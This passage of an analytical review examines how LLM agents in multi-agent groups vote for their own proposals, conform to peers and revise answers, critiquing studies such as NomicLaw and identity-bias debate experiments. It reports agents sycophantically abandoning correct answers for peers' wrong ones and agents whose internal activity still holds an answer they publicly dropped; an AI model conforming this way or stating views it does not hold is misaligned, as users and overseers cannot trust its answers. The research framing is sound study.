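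Mixing models could also lower the self-voting rate because agents vote for better proposals when they have them. A weak model has better proposals to choose from when it is grouped with stronger models than when it is grouped with copies of itself. A fair-minded agent would then vote for itself less often in the mixed group, even though its fairness hadn't changed.

Peer support, the share of the other agents' votes that a proposal receives, would help distinguish these explanations. If a model's self-vote rate fell in mixed groups but still exceeded its peer support by the same amount, after correcting for group size, then mixing would have changed the proposals but not the bias. The logs that Hota and Jokinen released record every vote and proposal, so researchers could calculate peer support and measure how similar the proposals were without rerunning the game.

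### Wins and deadlocks

Win counts roughly indicate peer support. Of the 120 mixed rounds, 90 produced a winner and 30 were undecided. DeepSeek-R1 won 21 rounds and Llama2 won 16, while Gemma3 and Llama3 won only one each. Luck is a poor explanation for these differences, because if all ten models had been equally likely to win, the probability of a result at least this uneven would have been about three in ten million.

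Llama3 voted for itself in about 53 rounds, which gave its proposal a one-vote head start each time, but it won only once. The other agents can't have backed it often, so Llama3 seems to have rated its proposals much more highly than its peers did. A legal dilemma has no answer key, so these results can't show whether Llama3 was wrong. Gemma3 was just as unsuccessful but almost never voted for itself. Its record is also hard to interpret, because it gave nearly every vote to a rival and so needed more support from others to win.

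Hota and Jokinen also compare how often each model won in mixed groups and in same-model groups. From mixed to same-model groups, Gemma3's win rate rose from 1% to 19% and Gemma2's rose to 17%, while Llama2's fell from 13% to 6%. They conclude that same-model groups make the competition more equal by boosting weaker models. This can't be right, because the winner in a same-model group is always a copy of that model. If every round has a winner, the five copies each win 20% of the time on average, however good their proposals are. The average falls below 20% only when some rounds end without a winner.

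The same-model win rates therefore measure how often each group reached a decision rather than deadlocking. Gemma3's 19% means that its copies reached a decision in 19 of their 20 rounds. Gemma2's copies decided 17, DeepSeek-R1's 15 and Llama2's only 6. Llama2 also has the 87% self-vote rate, and 14 undecided rounds out of 20 is about what one would expect at that rate.

Gemma2 is more surprising, with a self-vote rate of 55% but only three undecided rounds. A group of only self-voters would have tied every time, so Gemma2's habitual self-voters must have shared groups with copies that regularly voted for someone else. Copies of the same model, facing the same dilemma with the same record of play, behaved in opposite ways, which a fixed bias in Gemma2 can't explain on its own. Small differences early in a run, such as who wins the first round, may have led the copies to take different roles.

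Agents also scored well when they deadlocked. If an undecided round rewarded all five agents, Llama2's copies earned a total of 410 points over 20 rounds, while Gemma3's copies, which almost always agreed on a law, earned 215.

### Returned votes and repeated votes

The study includes several other measures of how agents vote, and these too depend on group size. The "random" columns show what agents would score if they picked among all the proposals at random:

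| | Mixed groups | Random, ten agents | Same-model groups | Random, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returns a vote to a supporter from the previous round | 16% | 10% | 45% | 20% |
| Votes for the same agent as in the previous round | 28% | 10% | 57% | 20% |
| Share of possible voting links used | 11% | 11% | 25% | 25% |

Group size affects how often votes are returned by chance, but that doesn't fully explain the difference in the reciprocity index (first row). Returned votes were 1.6 times the random level in mixed groups and 2.25 times in same-model groups. Hota and Jokinen interpret this as tit-for-tat between copies. However, each agent has only one vote, so it can't both vote for itself and repay a supporter. An agent like Llama2, which gave itself 87% of its votes, has few left for returning favours. Unless the other models voted for themselves much less, the 45% may include agents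 that voted for themselves two rounds running and were counted as returning their own vote. The published definition doesn't rule this out.

The second row measures how often agents stick with the same choice. Agents in mixed groups changed their vote in 72% of consecutive rounds, compared with 43% in same-model groups. The rates of repeated voting are almost identical as multiples of the random level, at 2.8 for mixed groups and 2.85 for same-model groups. After the correction used for self-votes, the rates are 0.20 for mixed groups and 0.46 for same-model groups. Hota and Jokinen suggest that copies settle on a consensus and keep to it. That may be true of Gemma3's copies, but not of Llama2's, which rarely agreed. Agents that keep voting for themselves also count as repeating their vote, so part of this result is probably self-voting counted again.

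The third row depends only on group size, so it contains no information about behaviour. When each of n agents casts one vote and can link to n − 1 others, the share of links used is always 1/(n − 1), provided that the count includes self-votes. This gives 11% for ten agents and 25% for five, with no variation, which is what the paper reports. Hota and Jokinen take the higher figure as a sign of denser endorsement in same-model groups, but it results from those groups having five agents instead of ten.

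Two other measures, turnover and stability, hardly differ between mixed and same-model groups. Agents moved in or out of the winning side in 39% of consecutive rounds in mixed groups and 36% in same-model groups. Once on the winning side, they stayed there for 55% of the remaining rounds in mixed groups and 53% in same-model groups. The paper's discussion section nevertheless describes mixed groups as having more turnover and same-model groups as having "elevated" stability, although stability was slightly lower in same-model groups.

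### Three behavioural types

Hota and Jokinen sort the ten models into three types, using two statistical methods that group models with similar voting records. "Collaborative Builders" return votes, switch sides and win often. "Competitive Soloists" vote heavily for themselves, form unstable alliances and seldom win. "Stable Consistentists" are cautious and tend to hold minority positions. The wins and self-vote rates in the paper's own text fit this scheme badly:

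| Model | Type | Wins in 120 mixed rounds | Self-vote rate in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Collaborative Builder | 21 | |
| Llama2 | Collaborative Builder | 16 | 87% (same-model) |
| Phi4-Reasoning | Stable Consistentist | 13 | |
| Granite3.3 | Stable Consistentist | 12 | |
| Phi4-Mini-Reasoning | Stable Consistentist | 12 | |
| Phi4 | Stable Consistentist | 8 | |
| Gemma2 | Competitive Soloist | 4 | 55% (same-model) |
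| Qwen3 | Stable Consistentist | 2 | 74% (same-model) |
| Gemma3 | Competitive Soloist | 1 | 3% (mixed) |
| Llama3 | Competitive Soloist | 1 | 44% (mixed) |

Gemma3 is classed as a heavy self-voter, even though it had the lowest self-voting rate of any model in the mixed groups. Llama2 is classed as a collaborator, even though it had the highest self-voting rate reported in the text for same-model groups. Qwen3 also voted for itself more often than Gemma2 in same-model groups, but only Gemma2 is classed as a Soloist. Llama3 fits its label well. The three Soloists clearly have low win rates in common, but Qwen3, which is not a Soloist, won even less often than Gemma2.

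The agreement between the two statistical methods isn't enough to validate the types, because both used the same measures of the same ten models. The types might fit better within one of the two conditions, but Llama2's figures suggest that a model can be a collaborator in one kind of group and a soloist in the other. If so, "self-voter" would describe how a model behaves in a particular group rather than the model itself.

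### Points, and later law-making systems

Every NomicLaw agent played for the same points, so the game can't show how much of the self-voting the points caused. Llama2's copies came close to the equilibrium in which every agent votes for itself, but perhaps they would have done so without the points. The points can't fully explain the self-voting, however, because Gemma3 and Llama3 had the same incentive in the same mixed groups, yet Gemma3 voted for itself 3% of the time and Llama3 44%. Models evidently differ in how they respond to the points, in how they judge their own proposals, or both.

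Two related systems from 2026 don't settle the question, because neither repeats the comparison between same-model and mixed groups. *Mixture-of-Models* combines different models and has each agent distribute up to 100 points among the other agents' proposals. It hides which model wrote each proposal and doesn't let agents vote for themselves, partly to stop them from gaming the system, so there are no self-votes to count.

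In Rehm's (2026) *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, agents live under the laws they pass, whereas NomicLaw's rules never take effect. Five agents share a fishery, write laws as short computer programs and pass them by majority vote. Some of the laws permanently remove a member so that the fish will last longer. Agents wrote many of these as general rules, and a trial run before the vote showed whom each rule would remove. Agents running Qwen 3.5 122B, one of eight newer models in the study, approved their own bills 85% of the time when the trial run named another agent and 3% of the time when it named them. In seven of the eight models, agents were less willing to support their own bill if it would remove them.

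Agents in Rehm's game vote yes or no on each bill, so they can approve both their own bill and a rival's, and the 85% is therefore not a self-vote rate. But the drop to 3% shows that having written a proposal is not enough to make an agent vote for it when the agent would lose its place in the group if it passed.

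## Question-answering groups: authors hidden or named

The NomicLaw agents competed for points over legal dilemmas with no correct answer. Tian and colleagues gave a mixed-model group science questions with correct answers, and they mention no reward for winning. GPT-5 still voted for its own answer 81% of the time, even when the ballot hid who wrote each answer. With four answers on the ballot, that is a corrected rate of 0.75, about twice the highest rate in NomicLaw's mixed groups (0.38) and not far below Llama2's rate among its own copies (0.84). An agent in a mixed group can therefore have a high self-vote rate, even with no stated reward for winning.

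### Three versions of the ballot

Gemini, GPT-5, Grok and Claude, the four 2025 models from the quasar example, answered the GPQA-Diamond questions under three conditions. In the default condition, labels such as "agent1" hid the authors, and agents couldn't see one another's votes. The second condition named the model behind each answer but still hid the votes. The third used anonymous labels again but let each agent see who had already voted for which answer and why.

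Tian and colleagues never combined named authors with visible votes, so their experiment can't show whether the two changes reinforce each other.

Agents worked at their own pace in all three conditions. The list kept only each agent's latest answer, so the final ballot had four answers and the chance level was 25%.

### What changed when agents saw names

GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, which gives the counts in brackets:

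| | Authors hidden | Authors named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's self-vote rate | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| GPT-5's corrected rate | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Questions on which GPT-5's answer won | 29.8% (59) | 40.9% (81) |
| Ties | 14.1% (28) | 23.2% (46) |
| Ties with at least two self-voters | 22 | 43 |

Three of the four models voted for themselves more often when the ballot named the authors. GPT-5 had the largest increase. The paper's text gives exact rates only for GPT-5, and the other models' rates are in a chart.

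Naming the authors explains only a small part of GPT-5's self-voting. Its self-voting rate was 56 points above chance with authors hidden, and about seven points higher with authors named.

Tian and colleagues report no significance test for these comparisons. A rough test that treats the two conditions as separate samples suggests that chance alone would produce a change in self-voting as large as GPT-5's about 4% of the time. The figure is about 2% for the increases in ties and in GPT-5's wins. The evidence on GPT-5's self-voting is weaker than the 4% figure suggests, because Tian and colleagues singled out the largest of four changes. Both conditions used the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would be a better test.

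GPT-5's extra wins are also hard to explain by self-voting alone. It won 22 more questions with authors named but cast only about 15 more votes for itself. Other agents may have trusted an answer more when it carried GPT-5's name. Tie-breaking is another possible cause, because there were 18 more ties, and the developer's list of agents decides ties. If GPT-5 came early in that list, it could have gained wins without gaining any support.

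Tian and colleagues conclude that naming authors leads to more self-voting, which makes agreement harder. In support of this, ties with at least two self-voters rose by 21, while all other ties fell from six to three. Of the 46 ties, 43 had two or more self-voters, but this is weaker evidence because many decisive votes do too. For example, when an answer wins by three votes to one and the losing agent voted for itself, the winning agent must also have voted for itself.

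### Can an agent find its own answer on an anonymous ballot?

Tian and colleagues argue that anonymous labels effectively guarantee a vote that ignores identity, because agents carry no memory from one question to the next. But an agent needs no memory of earlier questions to recognise an answer it has just written. In their formal description of the system, they don't specify whether agents know their own label or can still see their earlier working when they vote. They also name no public code that would settle these questions.

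Other systems reveal more or less than this one about who wrote each answer. Kaesberg removes explanations and statements of agreement from each solution before the vote, so an agent has little of its own style to recognise. The documentation for Swarms, a software framework for groups of agents, describes a format that fully reveals authorship. Each agent receives its own earlier answers as its side of the conversation and its peers' answers under their names, so it can tell which answers are its own.

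Two cases suggest that anonymous labels can confuse agents. On the quasar question, the Claude agent first answered 6 gigaparsecs, then criticised "Agent1" for an answer of about 6.1. The paper treats Agent1 as another agent, but the two figures are so close that the Claude agent may have been criticising itself.

The second case comes from MassGen (2026), an open-source system in which agents also revise their answers, restart and vote. In a MassGen case study with three models from 2025 or earlier, the first agent called itself "Agent 2" when it explained its vote. If agents can mistake their own labels, some recorded self-votes may be accidental, and some votes for other agents may have been intended as self-votes.

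Naming the authors also tells agents who wrote the other answers. GPT-5 learns which ones came from Gemini, Grok and Claude, and its votes may reflect a bias for or against those models. An experimenter could separate this effect from that of knowing which answer is its own by marking only the voter's own answer, or by putting the wrong names on the answers. Wrong names would show whether a voter responds to the label, by choosing a rival's answer that carries its name, or to the content, by still choosing the answer it wrote.

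### Reasons for a self-vote other than bias

GPT-5 often voted for itself when no other agent did. With authors hidden, it cast about 160 self-votes and won 59 questions. At most 28 of the remaining 101 or so ended in ties, so GPT-5 voted for its own answer and lost outright on at least 73 questions. No other agent can have voted for GPT-5's answer on those questions, because an answer with two of the four votes at least ties.

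This calculation assumes that the 81% covers only the votes that counted, but no whole number of votes out of 198 rounds to 81.0%. The figure may leave out some questions, or it may include votes that a later answer cancelled. Cancelled votes would also make the chance level harder to calculate, since an early ballot may have had only two or three answers.

Many of the 73 lone self-votes probably involved no disagreement about the science. Agents vote for a whole written answer, and several answers can give the same multiple-choice option. Working alone, GPT-5 was right on 168 of the 198 questions and Gemini on 170, so both must have chosen the correct option on at least 140. If they did the same in the group, GPT-5 could often vote for itself or for Gemini and support the same option either way. As in NomicLaw's same-model groups, a slight preference for its own text could then explain many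 harmless self-votes.

#### Differences in accuracy

It also made sense for GPT-5 to favor its own answers over Claude's. Working alone, GPT-5 answered 84.8% of the questions correctly and Claude answered 68.2%. If their errors were independent, GPT-5 would be right in about 72% of the cases where exactly one of them was right.

The same argument does not hold for the other two models. Gemini scored 85.9% alone and Grok 85.4%, both slightly higher than GPT-5. When exactly one of GPT-5 and Gemini was right, it would be GPT-5 about 48% of the time, so GPT-5 had no reason based on overall accuracy to prefer its own answer to Gemini's. GPT-5 could still have had a reason on a particular question, such as a calculation that it had checked and Gemini had not.

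#### Revising before voting

An agent in this system can vote for its first answer, vote for a rival's, or put a rival's better idea into a new answer, which restarts the voting. The new answer may combine the best parts of the old ones, so the agent may have good reason to vote for it. That vote is recorded only as a self-vote, even though the agent took its rivals' work seriously.

The Claude agent revised its quasar answer after reading the others. Tian and colleagues don't report how often this happened, but agents in other systems often revise their answers. In *Multi-Agent LLM Committees for Autonomous Software Beta Testing* (2025), agents propose the next step in testing a piece of software, read every proposal and propose again before a final vote. About 20% of proposals changed between the first two rounds. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) also describes frequent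 revision and warns that a majority may not last, because an agent in it can find an error in its own answer.

*Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* has four agents with different teaching roles draft replies to a simulated student. The agents vote on the first drafts, revise them after reading one another's criticism, and vote again. Each ballot labels the drafts with random letters, partly to discourage agents from favouring their own. The draft that led the first vote lost the final vote in 56% to 70% of turns, depending on the voting rule.

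One of their examples also shows how revision can split a vote. A student was unsure whether the word for height relative to sea level was "altitude" or "elevation". After revising, two agents had nearly the same reply, which explained that "elevation" was the precise term and asked whether the distinction made sense. Each agent had 25 points to divide among the drafts. The two similar replies received 24 and 25 points, and a different reply won with 35. If those two agents favoured their own versions, self-voting would have helped the different reply win, but the example doesn't show who gave points to whom.

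Timing could help separate sound self-votes from habitual ones. The agent that writes the last answer has seen all the others and could borrow from them, while an agent with an older answer has seen a newer one and chosen not to revise. Self-votes should be much more common among agents that wrote last if most self-voting comes from absorbing rivals' ideas, but the order should matter little if agents vote for themselves out of habit.

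### When agents see earlier votes

Visible votes gave an early lead more influence. The answer that received the first vote won 54.1% of the time when votes were hidden and 67.8% when they were visible. The increase was 17 percentage points for Claude's answers, 11.3 for Gemini's and 8.8 for Grok's. For GPT-5's answers, the rate doubled from 40% to 80%, but such round figures could come from only a few questions.

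Some agents gave the existing majority as a reason for their vote. This can turn one self-vote into several votes for the same answer. Since agents don't wait for one another, a fast agent can vote for itself first, and slower agents then see that its answer is ahead.

The paper's chart includes self-vote rates with votes visible, but the text doesn't discuss them. Herding should push the group's average towards chance, because only the winner of a unanimous vote votes for itself. One vote in four is then a self-vote, whether or not the agents compared the answers.

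Copying can improve individual votes without improving the group's decision. In one test in *POIROT*, agents looked for the component that caused a failure. When they voted alone, 20% of individual votes were exactly right, compared with 36% after they read one another's reports. The group's accuracy didn't improve, because unanimous votes tripled and the group lost the benefit of independent opinions.

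Newer models may herd less. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports 13 experiments modelled on Music Lab, a study of how people choose unfamiliar songs when they can see which ones are popular. Language models were generally more easily swayed than people. Reasoning models and more capable models were swayed less than other models, but didn't reliably correct a group that had gone wrong. The agents recommended songs rather than choosing between their own answers and a rival's, so the result bears more on herding than on self-voting.

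A system can prevent this kind of herding by keeping votes secret until everyone has voted. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a proposal for groups of agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, describes two ways to do this. The software can withhold the results until the deadline, or each agent can submit a coded fingerprint of its vote and reveal the vote later, using the fingerprint to prove that the vote hasn't changed. Neither method would reduce self-voting, since GPT-5's self-voting rate reached 81% with votes hidden.

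### What the group lost

In the default condition, the group answered 173 questions correctly and 25 incorrectly. No agent had the right answer on nine of those 25, exactly one did on 11, and at least two did on the other five. Better voting could therefore have corrected at most 16 of the errors.

Self-votes could easily have made the group lose some of the five. If two agents have the right answer but each votes for its own version, each version gets one vote, and a wrong answer backed by the other two agents wins with two. On the 11 questions with a single correct agent, however, a self-vote by that agent was a vote for the right answer, and the group needed the other three agents to vote for that answer too.

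Votes can also go wrong for reasons unrelated to self-voting. According to Tian and colleagues, only the Claude agent realised that the brightest star in the six-star question would overwhelm the detector. Yet they also quote a voter who chose Gemini's answer, which gave the wrong total, and praised it for making this same point. Perhaps Gemini's answer mentioned the problem but still counted the star, or perhaps the voter confused the two answers.

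The paper gives no accuracy figure for the condition with named authors, so the effect of the extra self-votes and ties on accuracy is unknown. Some of those ties may have made no difference, because when two tied answers choose the same option, the result is the same whichever wins.

Even with authors hidden, voting added little to the best single model's performance. The group got only three more questions right than Gemini alone, which could easily be due to chance. On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems that includes murder mysteries, the group scored 68.3% and Gemini alone 69.6%. Votes may also be more likely to split on MuSR. When the group was wrong but at least one agent was right, two or more agents were right in 53% of cases, compared with 31% on GPQA-Diamond. However, Tian and colleagues counted self-votes only on GPQA-Diamond.

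### Vote records from working systems

Nobody appears to have repeated this experiment with models from 2026. Developers of working systems could do so with little extra work, because some of their software already records the votes. For example, an early version of MassGen saved each agent's answers and votes in separate files.

The case studies published by MassGen's developers can't give a self-vote rate, because there are too few of them and they were clearly chosen to show the system at its best. They do show that an agent can vote for itself and have the other agents agree. When three agents wrote short stories about a robot discovering music, the first agent voted for its own story twice. The second agent also preferred that story, finding it more detailed, and all three eventually voted for it. In another run, the agents reported which AI systems had won gold-medal scores at the 2025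 International Mathematical Olympiad. One agent switched to a rival's answer because it gave more detail about the scores, and the vote ended three to nil. Since both final votes were unanimous, the winner must have voted for itself each time.

Researchers need the agents' stated reasons as well as their ballots. In one GPQA-Diamond log that Del Giudice and colleagues published, an agent votes for itself, and a second agent also votes for it because the two share a family label. The second vote would count as peer support, although it has nothing to do with the quality of the answer.

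Vote totals alone can be misleading. In a MassGen run from November 2025, two agents wrote five answers each and restarted five and seven times, respectively. The final status file lists four votes from these two agents, two for the second agent's fifth answer and two for the first agent's first answer. The file apparently still includes votes from an earlier stage, and it doesn't record who cast each vote. A researcher would need each agent's final ballot to work out how many of the four were self-votes and how many of those still counted.

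## Debate experiments: do agents keep their own answer?

Agents in debate experiments, which revise their answers after reading one another's, often abandon their own answers. *When Identity Skews Debate* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) measured what an agent does after a peer disagrees with it. Telling the agent which of the two answers was its own usually made it more likely to adopt the other one. GPT-5 cast about four in five of its votes for its own answers, which suggests that it rarely gives way, but the two findings can both be true because Choi and colleagues counted revised answers, not self-votes.

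### Conformity and obstinacy

Each debate had five copies of one model. Every copy answered alone, then saw its own answer and one peer's, both with their reasoning. The standard prompt introduced the agent's answer as its own "most recent opinion" and the peer's as another agent's, then asked for an updated response. Choi and colleagues looked only at cases where the two answers differed:

conformity = cases in which the agent adopts the peer's previous answer ÷ all disagreements

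obstinacy = cases in which the agent repeats its own previous answer ÷ all disagreements

The two rates need not add up to 100%. On school maths problems, Llama 3.1 8B did neither in about 40% of its disagreements, presumably mostly because it arrived at a third answer.

High conformity doesn't prove that an agent defers to others, because it may have had doubts about its answer already. Choi and colleagues therefore built a model of how agents update their beliefs. An agent in this model holds some amount of belief in each possible answer, and the probability that it gives an answer is that answer's share of the total. Reading the two answers adds one weight to the agent's own and another to the peer's:

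conformity = (belief in the peer's answer + peer's weight) ÷ total

obstinacy = (belief in own answer + own weight) ÷ total

Suppose an agent has 3 units of belief in its own answer and 2 in the peer's, and gives its own answer a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 3. The total after the update is 9. Removing the labels should make the two weights equal, say 2 each:

| | Labels shown | Labels removed |
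|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 5/9 | 4/9 |
| Obstinacy | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Gap (conformity minus obstinacy) | 1/9 | −1/9 |

With labels, the gap of 1/9 is the sum of −1/9 from the agent's beliefs, which favour its own answer, and 2/9 from the weights, which favour the peer. Subtracting the gap without labels leaves 2/9, the part due to identity, which Choi and colleagues call the identity bias coefficient. A positive coefficient means that the labels shift the agent towards its peer, which they call sycophancy, and a negative one means self-bias.

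The subtraction is exact only if removing the labels leaves the total weight unchanged. If both weights became 1 instead of 2, the total would be 7 and the coefficient would be about 0.25 instead of 0.22. This error is small compared with the effects below.

In a same-model group, the gap without labels should be zero on average. Copies of one model wrote both answers, the prompt shows them in random order, and nothing else in it connects the agent to either. The agent can't tell which answer is its own, so it can't favour it for that reason. Anonymisation is therefore expected to work here, and most of the information comes from the gap with labels. Anonymising a mixed-model group would be a harder test, because an agent might recognise its own style.

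### How the labels changed agents' answers

Choi and colleagues tested five models, all from 2025 or earlier, on GPQA-Diamond, professional medicine questions, school maths and HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts. The identity bias coefficients were:

| | GPQA-Diamond | Medicine | HellaSwag | School maths |
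|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.098 | 0.307 | 0.252 | 0.080 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 | −0.015 | 0.100 | −0.145 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.331 | 0.408 | 0.539 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.262 | 0.584 | 0.311 | 0.092 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 | 0.200 | 0.249 | 0.079 |

The labels pushed agents towards the peer's answer in 18 of the 20 pairs of model and task. Only Mistral-7B showed self-bias, on medicine and maths. Qwen-32B showed the largest effect, on medicine. With labels, it adopted the peer's answer in 80% of disagreements and kept its own in 19%, a gap of 0.608. Without labels, the gap was 0.024.

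The table has no margins of error, but the gaps without labels give a rough idea of the noise. These should all be zero, but two reached −0.157, through chance or some asymmetry left in the procedure. Eleven of the 20 coefficients are larger than 0.157 in magnitude, all of them positive, while Mistral's two negative coefficients are smaller. On maths, Mistral did favour its own answer when it saw labels, with a gap of −0.302, but about half of that gap remained without them.

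There is therefore good evidence that agents are generally pushed towards the peer's answer, but I would not attribute all of this effect to identity. The standard prompt always shows the agent's own answer first and the peer's last, while the anonymous prompt shuffles them. A model that gives more weight to the last answer it read would look sycophantic under this design. The standard prompt also presents the peer's answer as the basis for an update. Keeping the labels while shuffling the order would show how much effect the labels have by themselves.

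#### Right answers lost and wrong answers corrected

Adopting a peer's answer is harmful only when the peer is wrong. Choi and colleagues call it subversion when an agent switches from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing a wrong peer, and correction when an agent switches from a wrong answer to the right one after seeing a right peer. For Qwen-32B on medicine, anonymisation cut the subversion rate by 64.3% and the correction rate by only 14.9%. Subversion also fell proportionally more than correction for most other pairs of model and task.

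In one example, a seven-month-old had persistent diarrhoea after a gut infection. A Llama-8B agent correctly blamed a temporary shortage of lactase, the enzyme that digests milk sugar. Its peer chose fructose intolerance, although its own reasoning pointed to the lactose in the baby's formula. With labels, the first agent worked through the case again and reached the right answer, but then switched to fructose intolerance because of what the other agent had said. Without labels, it kept the right answer.

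Labels sometimes helped. Choi and colleagues examined five GPQA-Diamond cases in which a Llama-8B agent kept a right answer with labels but lost it without them. Without labels, the agent weighed the answers evenly and reached the wrong conclusion in four cases, and in the fifth it rambled and never stated a final answer.

Anonymisation left the groups' accuracy largely unchanged. Choi and colleagues expected this because anonymisation adds no evidence. In their model, if every copy gives the right answer with probability 60%, then on average 60% of the weight an agent adds goes to the right answer, and its own probability of giving that answer stays at 60%. But the model gives a peer's answer the same weight whether the argument for it is good or bad, so it assumes that agents don't learn from good arguments.

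There may also be a simpler reason. If every agent copies its one peer, and no two agents share a peer, copying only moves the answers between agents. The majority vote at the end of the debate then has the same result as if every agent had kept its own answer.

### More peers, more rounds and assigned personas

Choi and colleagues also write that the bias can compound as the number of peers grows, but in their own experiment, Qwen-7B's coefficient fell on all four tasks when it faced four disagreeing peers instead of one.

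The worked example shows how this can happen. If four peers all give the same rival answer, each with a weight of 3, the total weight becomes 18 and the gap rises from 0.11 to 0.56, so the agent yields far more often. Without the labels, the same total weight is spread evenly over the five answers, and the gap is still 0.38 because four of the five oppose the agent's answer. The coefficient is the difference between the two gaps, which falls from 0.22 to 0.18. A larger majority therefore makes agents yield more, but less of the yielding depends on the labels.

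A second round of debate raised the coefficient, so the labels' effect seems to build up as agents respond to answers that the labels have already influenced.

Giving the agents different personas lowered the coefficient. On the medicine questions, one copy played a doctor and the others an assistant, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer. The coefficient fell from 0.408 to 0.374 for Qwen-7B, from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B and from 0.200 to 0.122 for GPT-OSS-20B. The paper calls these groups heterogeneous, but every agent in a group ran on the same model. It tested no mixed-model groups like those in NomicLaw, so it can't show whether mixing models changes how agents revise.

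The Qwen-7B agents adopted the doctor's answer in 52% of disagreements and the assistant's in 64%, so they did not defer to the doctor in particular. Anonymisation cut both rates by exactly a third. These figures may rest on very few cases, since the published rates match 12 of 23 cases for the doctor, falling to 8 with anonymisation, and 9 of 14 for the assistant, falling to 6. The two personas were about equally accurate when working alone, so the agents had no good reason to prefer the doctor.

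### Agents that hold on to a choice

Other experiments have found agents that keep an answer because it is theirs. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then told it what another model had supposedly answered and how accurate that model was. They showed Gemma its own first answer in half the conditions and hid it in the other half.

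Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. When the other model disagreed, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. It seems to have mattered that the answer was Gemma's own, because the effect vanished when the experimenters attributed the visible first answer to a different model. In a trivial task where Gemma had to pick the even number out of two, the experimenters swapped its right answer for a wrong one. Gemma usually changed the wrong answer, so it wasn't blindly copying what it saw.

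But Gemma also overreacted to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, opposing advice shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as far as probability theory justifies, while supporting advice shifted it by about the right amount. On a two-option question, advice from a source that is right half the time gives no information, but Gemma still followed it more often than not unless its initial confidence was above about 77%.

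Marking an answer as the agent's own made the agent more likely to keep it in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, but usually less likely in the one by Choi and colleagues. The results may differ because the experiments changed different labels. Kumaran and colleagues changed only the label on the agent's own answer, and the adviser was always another model. Choi and colleagues removed the labels from both answers together, so their coefficient is the net effect of loyalty to one's own answer and deference to somebody else's. If deference is stronger, the coefficient is positive even when the agent has some loyalty to its answer. The experiments also presented the answers differently. Gemma saw its first answer as its own earlier turn in the conversation and the advice as just a letter, whereas agents in the debates read both answers with full arguments.

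#### Crediting the chosen option with more merits

In psychology, choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to remember or judge an option more favourably once they have chosen it. Kumaran and colleagues use the term for keeping an answer and growing more confident in it. In *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, Zhuang, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested models from 2025 or earlier for the bias in its original sense.

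In one memory test, models chose between pairs of options and later had to recall which features belonged to which option. Most of the 17 models were better at assigning good features to the options they had chosen than to those they had rejected, even though the full list was still available to them. Smaller models tended to be more biased than larger ones from the same family.

In a second test, which did not depend on recall, one agent chose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral traits. A second agent, told of the choice, then interpreted the neutral traits, and GPT-4o scored how favourable each interpretation was, from −5 to 5. Most of the 19 models interpreted the chosen candidate's neutral traits more favourably than the other's. The 284 human volunteers, most of them graduates, did the same, with average scores of 2.11 for the candidate they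 chose and −2.17 for the other.

When the prompt stated that the candidate "was chosen by you", the score for the chosen candidate rose from 2.30 to 3.50 and the score for the rejected one fell from −1.6 to −2.3. A separate agent had made the choice, so telling a model that it had chosen may be enough to sway it. However, the evidence for the wording effect is weak, because the reported standard error for the first score is 2.09, larger than the rise, and Zhuang and colleagues tested the gap between the candidates under each wording but not the difference between the wordings.

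These agents all judged options they had not written. An agent in a propose-and-vote group has written its proposal and committed to it, so choice-supportive bias could lead it to vote for that proposal even if the model has no particular preference for its own writing.

### Changing an answer without being persuaded

An agent may change its answer after a debate for reasons unrelated to its peers. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave groups of five copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, multiple-choice questions on which the copies disagreed. When asked to reconsider without seeing any peer's answer, the agents changed 37% of their answers. Of the answers they kept, they switched 29.3% to a peer's answer when shown only the other agents' answers.

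Raw conformity rates therefore include many changes that a peer's answer did not cause. The identity bias coefficient is less distorted by this instability, which affects the gap both with and without labels. Instability also depends on the model and the wording of the prompt. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its answers without seeing a peer's, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. In a separate test of GPT-4o, an explicit request to reconsider produced about twice as many changes as a neutral request to answer again.

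Of the 960 stable answers that changed, 349 went from wrong to right, 295 from right to wrong, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. Hao and colleagues also let agents read their peers' full reasoning, which raised individual accuracy on the disputed questions to 45.9%, from 42.2% when agents reconsidered alone. The majority vote over all questions was right 77.35% of the time either way.

An agent can also state the majority's answer while its internal workings still reflect its own. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked four open models to complete facts that depend on an unstated step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. Three scripted peers then all gave the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-4B adopted that answer 8% of the time, Gemma-4-E4B 25%, Qwen3.6-27B 39% and Llama-3.1-8B 90%. When the experimenters hid Qwen3.5-4B's first answer, its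 rate rose to 89%. Kumaran and colleagues found a much smaller effect in the same direction with Gemma.

Ni and Zou used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words to look for the unstated country, or its equivalent in other questions. In three of the four models, agents that had given in still represented the original one well above the level for an unrelated comparison. When the first answer was hidden, this was true of all four models. Ni and Zou point out that a representation is not a belief, but an agent that has publicly given in may still have what it needs to favour its first answer on a secret ballot. This is a guess, because their agents never voted.

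Ni and Zou's agents changed their answers in response to a single peer at most 10% of the time, whereas the labelled agents of Choi and colleagues adopted a single peer's answer in 23% to 80% of disagreements. The choice of questions probably explains much of this difference. Ni and Zou kept only facts that the model had shown it knew. Choi and colleagues counted only cases where two copies of one model had given different answers, which selects questions the model is unsure about.

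### Yielding in debate and voting for oneself

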